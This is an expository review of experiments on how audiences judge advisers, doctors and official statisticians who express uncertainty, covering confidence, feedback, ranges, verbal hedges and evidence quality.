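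The studies also don't test whether people punish advisers for knowing less, the question that matters most to an honest adviser who knows little. In Study 12, some people saw a 75% interval and others a wider 95% interval, and the two worked equally well. But both intervals described the same state of knowledge, because a range has to be wider to capture the answer more often. Researchers would need to compare a narrow 95% interval with a wide one.

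### When the adviser turns out to be wrong

Confidence makes an error look worse. In the second of two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), 103 participants read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. According to an account by the British Psychological Society, participants found the confident witness more credible at first, but found the unsure one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

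MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by proposing that listeners presume a speaker's confidence is a valid clue to accuracy until they can compare it with the speaker's record. After that, they trust speakers who were confident when they were right and unsure when they were wrong. This seems to take some maturity. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children aged five and six considered how confident and how accurate an informant was, but only the adults considered whether the two matched.

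Sah and colleagues tested how much this depends on getting feedback. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. For each photo, an adviser gave a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be right. The confident advisers said 95% on average, and the others said 30%. For the first five photos, an adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. A second study with 377 people gave some of them free feedback, gave others none, and let the rest buy it with tickets for a prize lottery.

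| Credibility rating (higher is better) | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| First study, adviser right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| First study, adviser wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Second study, free feedback, adviser right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Second study, free feedback, adviser wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Second study, no feedback | 3.54 | 3.20 |

These ratings give a rough idea of when it pays to sound confident. Suppose confidence raises an adviser's rating by $g$ when the adviser is right and lowers it by $l$ when the adviser is wrong. An adviser who is right with probability $p$ gains on average from sounding confident if

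$$pg > (1-p)l, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

In the first study, $g$ was 0.33 and $l$ was 0.61, so confidence raises an adviser's rating on average only if the adviser is right more than 65% of the time. With free feedback in the second study, the threshold is 81%, although $g$ was not statistically significant there. Without feedback, the confident adviser gets a higher rating whether right or wrong, so there is no threshold. These calculations are rough because real advisers are rarely right or wrong five times in a row.

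How far people moved towards the advice followed a different pattern. With free feedback, it depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence made no significant difference. Without feedback, people moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser and 60% of the way towards an unsure one. It is reasonable to move less towards an adviser who claims only a 30% chance of being right, but the confident advisers were wrong as often as the unsure ones, and participants without feedback could not tell.

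When people could buy feedback to check their adviser, only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one, even though the confident advisers most needed checking. People punish a confident adviser more for a known error, but they are less likely to look for one. Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to hurt weather forecasters, whose record is easy to check, and to help political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague or too distant to test.

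People may still favor someone who shows some kinds of confidence, even after learning that he failed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people to choose a partner for a task with a cash prize. One candidate was confident about how he had done in a practice round and the other was not. Half the participants read the candidates' statements. The other half watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their background. The confident candidate sprawled across his chair and spoke firmly, while the other was hunched and quiet. In the first group, 68% chose the confident candidate, as did 69% in the second.

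Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Of those who had read the statements, 60% now chose the cautious candidate, while 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one. A second experiment with 201 people and a different task gave similar results. Tenney and colleagues think that people who show confidence through posture or a loud voice can later deny having claimed a particular score. Confident candidates lost this protection when their manner clearly referred to their performance.

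The cautious candidate in the written version had correctly said that he probably scored below average, and participants may have rewarded him for being right. But 40% preferred the candidate who had boasted and failed. If participants had made only the first choice, as patients and customers often do, about two-thirds would have passed over the cautious candidate.

### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

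Price and Stone found that people prefer overconfident forecasters, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people don't mind uncertain forecasts. Both can be true, because Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a definite prediction, while Price and Stone compared a moderate probability with a more extreme one. People could prefer "a 57% chance" to "the Cubs will win" and still prefer "an 80% chance" to both.

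Two studies point that way. In the seventh 2018 study, run in a laboratory, people's preference for uncertain over certain advice was stronger when the uncertain advice gave a larger probability. In the weight-guessing experiment, all the advisers gave a percentage, and without feedback people still rated those who gave about 95% above those who gave about 30%.

The experiments give advisers some reason to inflate the odds, though none to hide them. An adviser who believes that a team has a 60% chance of winning could say 80%, which still sounds candid about uncertainty and gives people a clearer lead. Gaertig and Simmons concluded in 2018 that advisers "do not have a realistic incentive to be overconfident", because people don't judge them more harshly for giving realistic odds. That holds for advisers whose only alternative is to claim certainty, but not for those who can exaggerate the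 odds.

Listeners may also think less of a forecaster who honestly says 60% because of the game being forecast. Even the best possible forecaster will give 60% for a close game, and may look worse than one who gave 90% for a one-sided game. To separate these explanations, researchers could have people choose between a calibrated forecaster and one who exaggerates, on the same games and with real money at stake, and show them the results. Price and Stone came close to this, but their students seem to have had no money at stake and may have paid little attention to the outcomes, as Sah and colleagues note.

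They also suggest that a 15-point exaggeration may have been too small to notice. Someone who claims to be right 90% of the time but is really right 75% of the time will miss about two of every eight forecasts. A forecaster who truly is right 90% of the time will miss two or more out of eight about 19% of the time, so a listener who has heard only eight forecasts can't easily tell the two apart. After 24 forecasts and six misses, a listener who had kept count would have reason to doubt the claim, since an honest 90% forecaster would miss six or more only about 3% of the time.

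## Doctors who say they are not sure

The advisers in the sports experiments lost standing when they said "I am not sure", but not when they gave odds. Patients have more at stake than sports fans, and usually can't check what a doctor tells them. According to *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021), Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, recommends that they explain any uncertainty about a diagnosis to the patient. Medical research includes some of the clearest evidence that doctors can lose trust by doing this.

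Some doctors avoid the risk by giving a diagnosis even when they are unsure. The same review describes interviews with 11 general practitioners in New Zealand about sudden low back pain. They often thought a specific diagnosis was neither possible nor helpful, but believed that patients wanted one. Some were open about the uncertainty, but others went against the guidelines and named a simple muscle or joint problem that they couldn't confirm, hoping to reassure patients and encourage them to exercise.

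### Three versions of the same visit

Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, recruited 71 parents in a large American city, 89% of them women. Each parent read about a doctor who saw a child with stomach pain that had lasted three weeks. The doctor was uncertain in all three versions of the story, and the researchers assigned one to each parent at random. The Medical Republic's *The right way to say you’re not sure* gives the gist of the wording:

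- "I'm not sure which disease this is."
- "It could be this disease or that disease."
- "It is most likely this disease."

Parents who read the first version thought the doctor was less competent, had less trust and confidence in the doctor, and were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. The other two versions got similar ratings. The pattern from the sports experiments also held when the speaker was a professional and the subject was a sick child.

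None of the doctors claimed to be certain, so the experiment compares ways of admitting doubt and can't show whether a doctor does better by hiding it. A parent who hears "it could be this disease or that disease" also learns what the doctor is considering. Parents may have marked down the doctor who said only "I'm not sure" for telling them less.

The study was also small, with about 24 parents per version. After Bhise and colleagues' correction for comparing three groups, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Significant results from studies this small tend to overstate the true effect. The study would also probably have missed a moderate difference between "could be" and "most likely", so it can't show that they work equally well.

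### Doubt in a doctor's manner

In *Effects of communication about uncertainty and oncologist gender on the physician-patient relationship*, Blanch-Hartigan, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) showed former cancer patients in the Netherlands videos of a consultation with an oncologist, so they didn't have to imagine the doctor's voice and face as readers of a written story do. Each person watched one version. The versions varied how much uncertainty the oncologist expressed, whether it came through in words or in manner, and whether the oncologist was a man or a woman.

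An uncertain manner made viewers trust the oncologist less (β = −0.72, standard error 0.15) and feel more inclined to seek a second opinion (β = 0.67, standard error 0.16). This was partly because the viewers themselves felt more uncertain. Neither uncertain words nor the oncologist's gender had a significant effect on either outcome.

These results seem to conflict with those from the American parents, who reacted to words. Parents who read "I'm not sure" may have imagined a hesitant doctor and penalized the hesitation. When an oncologist says something similar calmly on video, viewers may take it as a fact about the disease. The experiments didn't test this explanation, but it fits Tenney and colleagues' finding that people still preferred a candidate with a confident posture after learning that he had failed.

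If a doctor's manner affects patients' trust more than what the doctor says, doctors who hide their doubts may not gain much. Words are easier to control than hesitation, so a nervous doctor who gives a firm diagnosis could still lose the patient's trust.

### Recordings of real visits

Studies of real consultations have found that patients punish uncertainty much less. Gordon, Joos and Byrne (2000), in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, analysed audiotapes of 216 patients visiting 43 physicians. They found direct statements of uncertainty, such as "I don't know" or "It's not clear", in 71% of the visits. Patients were more satisfied when their physician made more of these statements.

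The same physicians also said more positive things, gave more information and did more to treat the patient as a partner, all of which patients like. Once Gordon and colleagues took these behaviours into account, expressions of uncertainty were no longer independently linked to satisfaction.

Patients could be more satisfied with visits in which doctors voice doubt, even if voicing doubt lowers satisfaction in every visit. In a made-up set of 200 visits, half are with warm doctors, who often voice doubt, and half are with brisk doctors, who seldom do. Voicing doubt lowers satisfaction by 5 percentage points with both kinds of doctor.

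| Doctors | Visits with doubt voiced | Satisfied | Visits without | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 80 | 85% | 20 | 90% |
| Brisk | 20 | 55% | 80 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 79% | 100 | 66% |

In the bottom row alone, doubt seems to raise satisfaction by 13 points. The correlation that Gordon and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a small penalty, no effect or a small benefit. It does suggest that a good relationship can outweigh any penalty.

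The review *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* summarises the result differently. It reports that expressions of uncertainty went with greater satisfaction only when physicians combined them with positive talk, partnership and information. That would mean that expressing uncertainty improves satisfaction when physicians also do these other things. The original finding is weaker, because the other behaviours may explain the satisfaction by themselves.

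Patients also influence how much doubt they hear. Physicians in these recordings expressed more uncertainty to patients who were better educated, wanted more information and asked more questions. A patient who asks whether the tablets will work and hears "I don't know" has at least received an answer, whereas someone reading a vignette can't ask anything and sees the doctor volunteer the doubt.

A real patient may also have known the doctor for years, while a vignette always introduces a new one. All the patients in Gordon's study were continuing patients, and according to the review they were men at a veterans' clinic in Oregon, with an average age of 62. Patients who had lost faith in their physician and left were missing from the sample, so the study could underestimate how often uncertainty drives patients away. But familiarity probably does make people more tolerant. In a survey of 550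 British patients that both reviews describe, Ogden and colleagues (2002) found that those who had known their doctor for less time expected expressions of uncertainty to damage their confidence more.

Finally, a real visit usually ends with a next step, such as a test, a prescription or a follow-up appointment, so the doctor's doubt is one part of a plan. In a short story, the doubt may be the main thing the reader remembers.

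Epstein and colleagues (2007) sent actors posing as patients with chest pain and other symptoms to 100 American doctors, and separately surveyed 4,746 of the doctors' real patients. Doctors who told the actors "I don't know" did not get lower ratings from their real patients for trust, knowledge or support. This design avoids the problem that a patient's questions affect the doctor's answers. But a couple of visits by actors give only a rough idea of how a doctor usually talks, and *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* notes that "I don't know" was the rarest response when the actors worried aloud about something serious. The study could therefore easily have missed a modest drop in ratings.

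The other study, by Cousin and colleagues (2013), combined an imagined consultation with films of Swiss general practitioners. Male patients were less satisfied when a female doctor expressed uncertainty. Female patients did not react this way, and a male doctor's uncertainty made no difference. The real consultations involved only 69 patients, so few of them can have been men seeing an uncertain female doctor, and the Dutch oncologist experiment found no effect of gender. It would be unwise to rely on this result without a larger study, but it would matter a great deal if it held up, because female doctors would then be punished more than male doctors for the same honesty.

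### A doctor who leaves the doubt out

Studies comparing doctors who mention doubt with doctors who don't would help a doctor decide whether to mention it at all. The 2022 review found no study of how leaving out uncertainty affected patients' experience of care. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues have since tested this with 111 members of the British public in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (2025).

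Each person watched two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. In one, the doctor discussed what might still be wrong and expressed uncertainty both directly and indirectly, while in the other the doctor expressed none. The researchers kept the doctor's manner and the rest of the conversation the same, and showed the videos in random order. People rated each consultation from 0 to 10 on several measures, then chose the one they preferred.

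An estimated 64% preferred the more uncertain version, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 73%. It also worried them more, by 1.14 points. The other measures barely changed:

| Measure | Change when the doctor communicated uncertainty | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | +1.14 | 0.42 to 1.85 |
| Perceived competence | +0.35 | −0.06 to 0.77 |
| Trust | +0.17 | −0.30 to 0.65 |
| Satisfaction | +0.21 | −0.35 to 0.78 |
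| Likelihood of returning if symptoms continued or got worse | +0.31 | −0.23 to 0.84 |

The confidence intervals are more informative than the lack of statistical significance. They include losses of up to about a third of a point in trust, but only very small losses in perceived competence. This is the best evidence that doctors can mention diagnostic uncertainty without seeming less competent.

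The participants were not typical patients. About two-thirds were over 50, and more than three-quarters had a degree. They also watched a stranger's consultation about a headache, so their own health was not at stake. The more uncertain doctor also gave more information, which was the reason participants cited most often for preferring him. A doctor who expressed uncertainty without any explanation might do worse, as the "I'm not sure" doctor did with the American parents.

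People's comments show why the averages changed so little. Some said that the mention of cancer made them nervous even though the doctor called it unlikely. Others worried more when the doctor didn't mention it, because they would have gone home wondering whether he had checked. Several preferred the uncertain version although it worried them. "I would always rather know the full truth," one wrote. A few thought the doctor lacked confidence. One of them disliked his offer of a further test at a second visit, though other patients might have found it reassuring.

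### A range around a personal risk

A doctor may know what a patient has and still be unsure of a number, such as the patient's chance of developing cancer. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about such numbers. The first is randomness. If 9 in 100 people like you will get colon cancer, nobody knows whether you will be one of them, even if the 9% is exactly right. The second is ambiguity, which is doubt about the 9% itself, perhaps because it comes from a small study or from people who were not much like you.

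Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, one box holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people choose the first box when red wins a prize, and choose it again when black wins. The second box can't have both fewer red balls and fewer black balls than the first, so these people must dislike not knowing the mixture. Some patients put off or refuse a medical decision for a similar reason.

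Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates*, tested how people react to ambiguity about their own health. In two online experiments, with 240 and 135 adults aged 40 and over, they gave people hypothetical estimates of their risk of colorectal cancer. Some got a single figure and others a range. Earlier focus groups by Han, described by van der Bles and colleagues, had compared "9%" with "somewhere between 5% and 13%".

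The range made people more worried about cancer, which Han and colleagues take as an example of ambiguity aversion. The chance of cancer need not be any higher. If your true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 13%, your overall chance is

$$0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 13\% = 9\%,$$

the same as for someone who hears only "9%". But according to van der Bles and colleagues, the people who saw a range did not see a central figure. Some may have fixed on the 13%, and their extra worry would then come from believing that the risk was higher, without any dislike of ambiguity. Adding "most likely about 9%" to the range would help to separate these explanations.

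The range caused more worry in text than in a picture, and more among people who were less optimistic by nature. On a bar chart that ran from 0% to 100%, it reduced worry and perceived risk, according to van der Bles and colleagues. A range of 5% to 13% takes up little of such a chart, which may make the risk look small. In the second experiment, which used more elaborate displays, the format made no clear difference.

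People who saw a range also paid less attention to how their risk compared with other people's. That seems sensible, since an uncertain estimate is a poor basis for judging whether your risk is above or below average. These experiments measured worry and perceived risk, so they don't show whether patients would trust a doctor less for giving a range.

Whether the range is worth the worry it may cause depends on what the patient can do with it. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* advises against always giving patients such ranges. One reason is that a single risk figure already expresses uncertainty. A patient told that 30 of 100 similar people will die within five years already has a lot to take in, without also hearing that the number could be anywhere from 22 to 38.

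The cost-loss rule suggests that the range is useful when it includes the risk at which a patient would accept treatment. A patient who would have a preventive treatment if the risk of cancer were above 3% would make the same choice at every value from 5% to 13%, so the range adds only worry. Another patient would accept the treatment only above 10%. This patient would decline it based on the best estimate of 9%, but might want another test before deciding, because the range extends above 10% and a better estimate could change the choice.

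### When no treatment is clearly best

Patients who have to choose a treatment face a harder kind of uncertainty, and some evidence from real visits suggests that hearing about it can leave them less satisfied with their decision. Politi, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *Communicating uncertainty can lead to less decision satisfaction*, studied 75 women at a breast health centre in Rhode Island. Each had options with no clear best choice, such as removing part or all of a breast when there were several small tumours. Forty-six had cancer, and the others were deciding how to prevent it.

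A researcher sat in on each woman's appointment with one of five surgeons. The researcher scored how much the surgeon involved the woman in the decision and how well he or she explained chance, the imprecision of the risk figures and the quality of the evidence. Telling a woman that something happened to "approximately 20-25 percent of women just like you" scored higher than saying it happened to "a small number of women". The surgeons mentioned uncertainty in general in 93% of appointments, but the imprecision of the figures in only 48% and the quality of the evidence in 28%.

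The women rated their satisfaction with the decision one or two weeks later, after deciding but before any surgery. Overall, those who had heard more about uncertainty were slightly less satisfied, but the difference was not statistically significant (β = −0.51, p = 0.15). Among the women with cancer, the difference was large and significant (β = −1.77, p < 0.002). Hearing about uncertainty had no detectable effect on which option the women chose, how aggressive it was or whether it matched the recommendation.

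The cancer result is so large that it should be treated with caution. If −1.77 comes from a logistic model, one extra point on the 0-to-4 uncertainty scale would multiply the odds of being highly satisfied by about 0.17. In a group where 55% would otherwise be highly satisfied, that would cut the share to about 17%. A slightly fuller explanation seems unlikely to do this much damage, and 46 women with five surgeons are too few for a precise estimate. The surgeons may also have talked more about uncertainty in the most difficult cases, where women would have been less happy with any decision.

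Surgeons earned points for explaining the numbers and the evidence clearly, not for expressing self-doubt with phrases such as "I'm not sure". They averaged only 33 out of 100, but the women with cancer still tended to be less satisfied with the decision when their surgeon scored higher. This goes against the idea that giving odds is always safe. However, the study didn't measure trust in the surgeon, and a woman can think highly of a surgeon who has told her that both options have serious drawbacks.

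In a companion paper, *The impact of physicians' reactions to uncertainty on patients' decision satisfaction*, Politi, Clark and colleagues (2011) studied 75 women and five surgeons at a breast health centre. Women were more satisfied when their surgeon reported more anxiety about uncertainty (β = 0.92, p < 0.01). The anxiety scores came from a questionnaire about how the surgeons felt and don't show what they told their patients. There were also only five scores, one per surgeon, so the result may reflect any other difference between the surgeons. Some accounts cite this group's work as evidence that voicing uncertainty *increases* satisfaction, but they seem to have misread this paper.

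### Wording and behaviour that soften the penalty

Ogden's survey covers the widest range of behaviour. In it, 66 general practitioners and 550 of their patients judged how 14 expressions of uncertainty, six things a doctor might say and eight a doctor might do, would affect a patient's confidence. The table shows the main answers beside the experimental results.

| What the doctor says or does | Reaction |
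|---|---|
| "I'm not sure which disease this is" | Less trust, lower perceived competence (Bhise and colleagues) |
| "It could be this disease or that disease" | Better than "I'm not sure" (Bhise and colleagues) |
| "Let's see what happens" | Among the most damaging to confidence (Ogden) |
| Asks a nurse for advice | Damaging to confidence (Ogden) |
| Looks something up in a book or on a computer | Harmless or even helpful (Ogden) |
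| Seems uncertain in manner | Less trust, more interest in a second opinion (Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues) |
| Explains what else it could be and what remains uncertain | More worry, no clear change in trust (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues) |

The patients also expected the spoken expressions to do more damage than the doctors expected. So the doctors in this survey underestimated the penalty. However, both groups were guessing how people would react, and nobody measured what happened after a real "I don't know".

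Reviewers often divide these expressions into explicit ones, such as "I don't know", and implicit ones, such as "probably" or "this could be". Patients generally take implicit doubt better, but they disliked "let's see what happens", which is implicit by this definition. In most of the table, patients react badly when the doctor expresses only doubt, and better when the doctor also offers possible causes or tries to find out more. Asking a nurse is an exception, because patients disliked it even though it is an effort to find out. Perhaps they think a doctor should know more than a nurse.

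Patients may also prefer implicit wording because they don't notice the doubt in it. The 2022 review points out that nobody knows whether patients recognise the doctor's uncertainty when it is implicit. Parents who read that something was "most likely" one disease may have taken this as a diagnosis, in which case their better ratings don't show that they accept doubt. This matters because many doctors seem to express doubt implicitly. *Clinicians’ tolerance for uncertainty and communication about uncertainty with older adults* reports that trainee doctors often expressed uncertainty to an actor who played an older patient, but mostly implicitly. Researchers could find out whether patients notice implicit doubt by asking them afterwards how sure the doctor had been.

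Involving the patient may also help. In the breast cancer study, uncertainty lowered satisfaction less among women whose surgeons involved them more in the decision (β = 2.42 for the interaction, p < 0.03). Politi has since written that doctors can ease the stress by acknowledging uncertainty consistently, showing patients how to cope with it and building it into the treatment plan. This is promising but not established, because the support for it comes from the same 46 women.

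Doctors can also explain what will happen next, including which symptoms to watch for and when to come back, advice known as a "safety net". *Patient and clinician experiences of uncertainty in the diagnostic process* (2021) lists this among the main strategies for managing uncertainty, along with talking through the best and worst cases. A safety net gives patients a way to act on the uncertainty. It may also protect trust, since patients in studies covered by *Building Trust in a Newly Established Physician–Patient Relationship* valued an explicit invitation to return. They also valued doctors who appeared confident, which fits the Dutch result on manner.

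A doctor following all this advice would say something like "It's probably a virus, but it could be early appendicitis, and I can't tell which yet. If the pain moves to the lower right side or gets worse, come back tonight." The doctor would speak calmly and ask what the patient is worried about. None of these studies tested that whole combination, and many recommendations have little research behind them. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* found 11 publications that advised doctors to acknowledge uncertainty openly, but only three studies whose data supported the advice. In one of the three, an experiment, cancer patients better understood how much survival times vary when the doctor discussed the variation.

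### Whether lost satisfaction is an acceptable cost

Politi and colleagues argue that some dissatisfaction may be unavoidable when doctors involve patients in decisions and tell them honestly how weak the evidence is. A woman who learns that nobody knows which operation is better loses the false comfort of an obvious choice. On this view, satisfaction is a poor measure of a good decision, and it would be better to measure whether she knows her options, has realistic expectations and chooses what suits her preferences.

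Cox, Hatfield and colleagues make a similar argument about diagnosis and conclude that doctors should err on the side of saying more. Letting patients ask for as much as they want isn't enough, they argue, because patients can't ask about something they have never heard of. Few people with a severe headache know that a brain scan can miss some bleeds, so few will ask about it, though many might want to know. Doctors may also guess wrongly about who wants more detail, since neither education nor a questionnaire on tolerance of uncertainty predicted people's preferences in the experiment. Guessing could also be unfair, since earlier studies found that American doctors gave black patients less information than white ones.

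*In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* accepts that doctors should generally avoid giving information that causes harmful worry, but argues that the benefits can sometimes justify it. It draws on research with dying patients. Doctors once feared that an honest prognosis would harm these patients, but later studies found that patients preferred honesty and that it helped build trust.

There are reasonable objections. About a third of the people in the British experiment preferred the doctor who left out the uncertainty, and for them the extra worry may have brought little benefit. Politi and colleagues themselves cite research that anxiety can make medical information harder to understand, so a frightened patient may be less able to choose. One participant in the British study said that hearing the word cancer would make them push for tests that were probably unnecessary. Satisfaction is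 a poor measure of how good a decision is, but a dissatisfied patient may not return.

Doctors have the strongest reason to admit uncertainty, even if patients think less of them for it, when the patient has to act on that uncertainty. A woman choosing between two operations needs to know that the evidence doesn't favour either, and a patient who may have to return needs to know that the first diagnosis could be wrong. Doctors have much less reason to give a range around a risk figure when every value in the range leads to the same choice.

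Hiding doubt can do harm that a patient's rating at the end of a consultation won't reflect. The 2021 review describes interviews by Black and colleagues with 27 British patients who learned they had cancer only after going to an emergency department. Their general practitioners had often first given a harmless explanation for their symptoms without discussing other possible causes, and some patients may have held on to that explanation because they were afraid of finding out they had cancer. Many of them might still have rated that first visit highly. Because the interviews covered only cases that went wrong, they don't show how often reassurance is justified.

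Patients can also lose trust in doctors who stay silent, once they notice the silence. *What Should We Aim for when Addressing Uncertainty from Serious Illness?* reports on focus groups in which one patient said she and her husband had discussed end-of-life care because nobody would tell them how bad things were. "I just wish people would come clean," she said.

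## Ranges around official statistics and public-health evidence

Several large experiments have tested whether people think less of an official figure, or of those who produced it, when they learn that it is uncertain. Most people who read that unemployment has fallen don't have a symptom to worry about or a decision to make, as patients often do when a doctor is unsure, and they know the statisticians only as "officials".

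### A range or a sentence

Van der Bles and colleagues ran four survey experiments and a fifth on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in all. In the first, 1,122 people in Britain read one of three figures: the number of unemployed people in the country, the number of tigers left in India (2,226) or the rise in the average global temperature since 1880 (0.85°C). One group saw only the figure, a second also saw a range, such as 1,945 to 2,491 tigers, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then gave ratings from 1 to 7.

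| Average rating | Figure only | With a range | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem more uncertain without significantly lowering trust in anything. The sentence lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. Results were similar for all three topics.

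In the experiments on advisers and doctors, people mostly penalised first-person doubt such as "I'm not sure". The sentence here expresses no self-doubt, but it still reduced trust, probably because readers imagined a bigger error than the range allowed. In a later experiment, the loss of trust in the number was entirely explained by how uncertain people thought it was. So people may have lost trust because they concluded that the number could be far off, rather than because they minded the admission of uncertainty.

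The second experiment, with 877 people, varied the size of the uncertainty around the unemployment figure. Some ranges were half or twice as wide as the original, and the verbal wording varied between "slightly", "somewhat" and "a lot" higher or lower. The size did not significantly affect how uncertain the number seemed. People trusted the number and its source slightly more when the uncertainty was small than when it was medium, but large uncertainty did not differ significantly from either. Even the widest range extended only about 10% either side of 1.48 million, and few readers can know whether that is a lot for a labour survey. Statisticians with unusually good data may therefore get little credit for a narrow range.

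The third experiment compared formats. Its 1,200 participants read a short news story in which unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a true figure between 17,000 and 215,000. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. Putting the range in brackets after the figure lowered trust in the number by 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant. But trust fell by about half a point when the same margin appeared as "±99,000", or when the story gave the range without the central figure.

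Van der Bles and colleagues recommend giving the figure followed by the range, but the evidence for preferring this to "±" is weak. The confidence interval for the bracketed range's effect on trust runs from a loss of 0.56 points to a gain of 0.36, so it could have lowered trust as much as the other formats did. In the fourth experiment, neither format significantly lowered trust. No format in the third or fourth experiment lowered trust in the civil servants responsible, compared with giving no uncertainty.

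The fourth experiment used a contested figure, net migration from the European Union, and a sample of 1,050 people that matched the British population on age, gender and region. People with favourable views of immigration trusted the figure and the civil servants more than people with unfavourable views did. But both groups reacted to the uncertainty in the same way, and only the explicit sentence lowered trust in the figure.

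For the fifth experiment, BBC News randomly showed its readers different versions of a story on 15 October 2019. One version said unemployment "rose to 3.9%", and another added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range found the figure slightly more uncertain, but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did. This was a demanding test because the story said the rate had risen from 3.8%, which lies inside the range, so a careful reader could see that the rise might not be real.

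However, all 1,531 people in the analysis had chosen to click on a link to a university survey. About three-quarters were men, a similar share had a degree, and on average they rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7. People who distrust official statistics were probably less likely to take part.

### Pandemic figures in 12 countries

The uncertainty was much larger in Kerr and colleagues' international experiment, run between March and May 2020. All 10,519 participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. For some, the text added a range of 10% to 34%, so the true figure could have been twice the estimate. The range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points out of 7. Saying instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" lowered it by 0.26 points, and lowered trust in the people who produced the number by 0.12 points.

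These effects are small. Which version people read explained 0.6% of the variation in their trust in the number, while their country explained about 8%. The range lowered trust more in South Korea than elsewhere. South Korea, Japan and France all score high on an index of how uncomfortable a society is with uncertainty, but the Japanese and the French showed no such reaction.

A follow-up with 2,309 people in Britain compared the current number of daily deaths (555, with a range of 439 to 698) with a forecast for the coming week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). The range had no significant effect on trust in either number or in its source. But people who saw the range around current deaths found the number no more uncertain than people who didn't (3.70 against 3.72). Many may have skipped the brackets, in which case their trust in the number is weak evidence of how they react to uncertainty.

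People rated the forecast as more uncertain than the current figure even when they saw no range, but they trusted it no less. That fits the surveys in which people expected some error in a weather forecast. Kerr and colleagues also cite a contrary experiment, in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

### When the evidence itself is weak

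Ranges like these don't show the quality of the underlying evidence, which was often weak early in the pandemic. Britain's case fatality rate, the share of people with a positive test who died, was hard to interpret because few people could get a test and doctors could not always tell whether the virus had caused a death.

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, tested how people react to warnings about the quality of evidence. Their three experiments had 6,489 British participants. In the first, in April 2020, everyone read that an estimated 8 of every 100 people who tested positive would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because data were lacking. Both warnings lowered trust in the figure and made people less willing to base decisions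 on it or have the government do so, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The table compares these warnings with the other messages. Each figure is the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone.

| What people read besides the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range (van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments) | −0.15 | −0.03, not significant |
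| A range (Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries) | −0.11 | −0.04, not significant |
| "Could be higher or lower" (van der Bles and colleagues) | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| "Could be higher or lower" (Kerr and colleagues) | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Uncertain evidence, experts disagree (Schneider and colleagues) | −0.24 | Not reported |
| Uncertain evidence, lack of data (Schneider and colleagues) | −0.28 | Not reported |

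An effect of −0.15 means that if you picked at random one reader who saw the range and one who didn't, the one who saw it would trust the number less about 54% of the time. With no effect, it would be 50% of the time, and with an effect of −0.55, about 65%.

Telling people that the evidence is weak seems to reduce their trust in the number roughly twice as much as giving a range does, though the experiments used different numbers at different times. The drop in trust may be justified rather than a punishment for honesty, because nobody has worked out how much trust the fatality rate deserved.

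In the second experiment, people trusted the figure more when they read that experts largely agreed on it, but not significantly more when they read that there was a lot of data. In the third and main experiment, describing the evidence as high quality made no significant difference to trust compared with not mentioning its quality. Describing the quality as low or unknown lowered trust.

People seem to assume that a published figure rests on good evidence unless someone tells them otherwise. An authority with weak evidence can therefore keep as much trust as good evidence would earn if it doesn't mention the quality of the evidence. This gives it a reason to stay silent, even if audiences respond sensibly to what they are told.

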